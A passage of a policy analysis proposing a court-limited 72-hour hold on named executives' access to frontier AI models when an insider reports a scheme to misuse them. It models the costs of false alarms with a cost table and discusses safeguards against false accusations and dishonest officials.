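The committee is the most useful part for an insider, because it would let her go to directors who already know how the company monitors its models. But the accord doesn't say that the committee can withdraw anyone's access. The monitoring it calls for covers dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, and models that break into other systems, but not how leaders use the models. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, so each company can choose its own.

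Illinois's audit law makes outside audits a legal duty, which a chief executive could not abandon as easily as a voluntary promise. But auditors mostly examine what has already happened, so an audit by itself wouldn't stop a scheme in its first week. It could still shorten a later response if the auditors insisted on reliable logs and learned how to read them.

### A 72-hour hold

A laboratory's contract could let its outside evaluator freeze named people's access to a model for 72 hours if an insider gave a sworn statement and an independent director agreed. The freeze would preserve the logs and lapse unless a judge extended it. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose a short emergency stop, but they would have an independent body extend it instead of a judge.

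In the earlier example, an insider with good evidence reports on day 3 and the order takes effect on day 9. With the hold, the chief executive loses access on day 3. The evaluator checks the evidence over the next two days, which leaves one day for a judge to extend the hold. If the hold lapses on day 6 and the chief executive needs two more days to finish, he finishes on day 8, one day before the order takes effect.

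The lawyers should therefore file on the first day, before the evaluator finishes. The contract would give the evaluator a legal claim of her own, which the engineer lacks, but it cannot make a judge act faster. The Delaware court heard the CBS directors two days after they sued, whereas Anthropic waited 17 days for its injunction in March. Three days may therefore be too short. Congress faced a similar problem with urgent surveillance of suspected foreign agents, which the Attorney General can approve before applying to a court. It originally allowed 24 hours for the application, then raised the limit to 72 hours in 2001 and seven days in 2008.

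To compare false alarms with missed cases, suppose there are 210 warnings across the industry. Ten are strong, of which two are true, and 200 are weak, of which one is true. Suppose also that a hold on an innocent person's access costs $3 million in lost work and legal fees, that a successful entrenchment costs $5 billion, and that a hold prevents entrenchment in half of the true cases where it is used.

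| Policy | Innocent people frozen | Cost of false alarms | Expected cost of cases not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a hold | 0 | $0 | $15 billion | $15 billion |
| Hold on strong warnings | 8 | $24 million | $10 billion | About $10 billion |
| Hold on every warning | 207 | $621 million | $7.5 billion | About $8.1 billion |

On these numbers, the best policy is to act on every warning, even though 207 of the 210 people whose access was frozen would be innocent. But once rivals and cranks learned that any complaint could freeze an executive's access, they would send more. About 635 extra false warnings would make this policy worse than acting only on the strong ones. A sensible compromise is to preserve the logs after a weak warning, which costs almost nothing, and impose a hold only if the evaluator finds something suspicious in them.

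The hold also has to be narrow. A three-day hold on the whole company, costing $300 million, would be worthwhile only if the warning had more than about an 11% chance of being true. For a hold on one person's access, the threshold is about 0.1%. The Commerce Department's order in June was broad and left Anthropic without its flagship model for 18 days.

Laboratories can survive much longer interruptions when they choose them. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has delayed training its next model until at least January. The delay is at least six weeks, or 14 times as long as the hold. But Anthropic's leaders chose it and can end it themselves, so it is weak evidence about whether they would accept a stop from someone else.

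### Rivals, investors and officials

A rival might persuade a laboratory's employee to make a false accusation just before a launch. An investor could also profit from one by betting against the laboratory's shares. Anthropic's shares, for example, were listed on Nasdaq in November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A sworn statement would discourage some false accusations, because lying in it would be a crime. A narrow hold would not delay the launch, and the evaluator could keep the hold confidential until the judge had ruled.

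Dishonest officials are harder to guard against. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that Amodei's essay on legislation discussed at length how to control AI but never how to control the officials with the power to stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that no arrangement fully solves this problem, because every supervisor needs a supervisor. They propose publishing the reasons whenever someone overrides a stop, allowing fast appeals, and making supervisors wait before taking a job at a laboratory. They also propose recording and reviewing decisions not to act, which would make it harder for a friendly official to ignore a warning quietly.

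The law could also limit what a hold can do. A hold should be able to remove access but never grant it, so that a chief executive with friends in government couldn't use one to get access to a model. It shouldn't change who sits on the board or who owns the weights. Nobody should be able to renew a hold on the same evidence after a judge has refused to extend it, because repeated 72-hour holds could lock out an honest executive for months.
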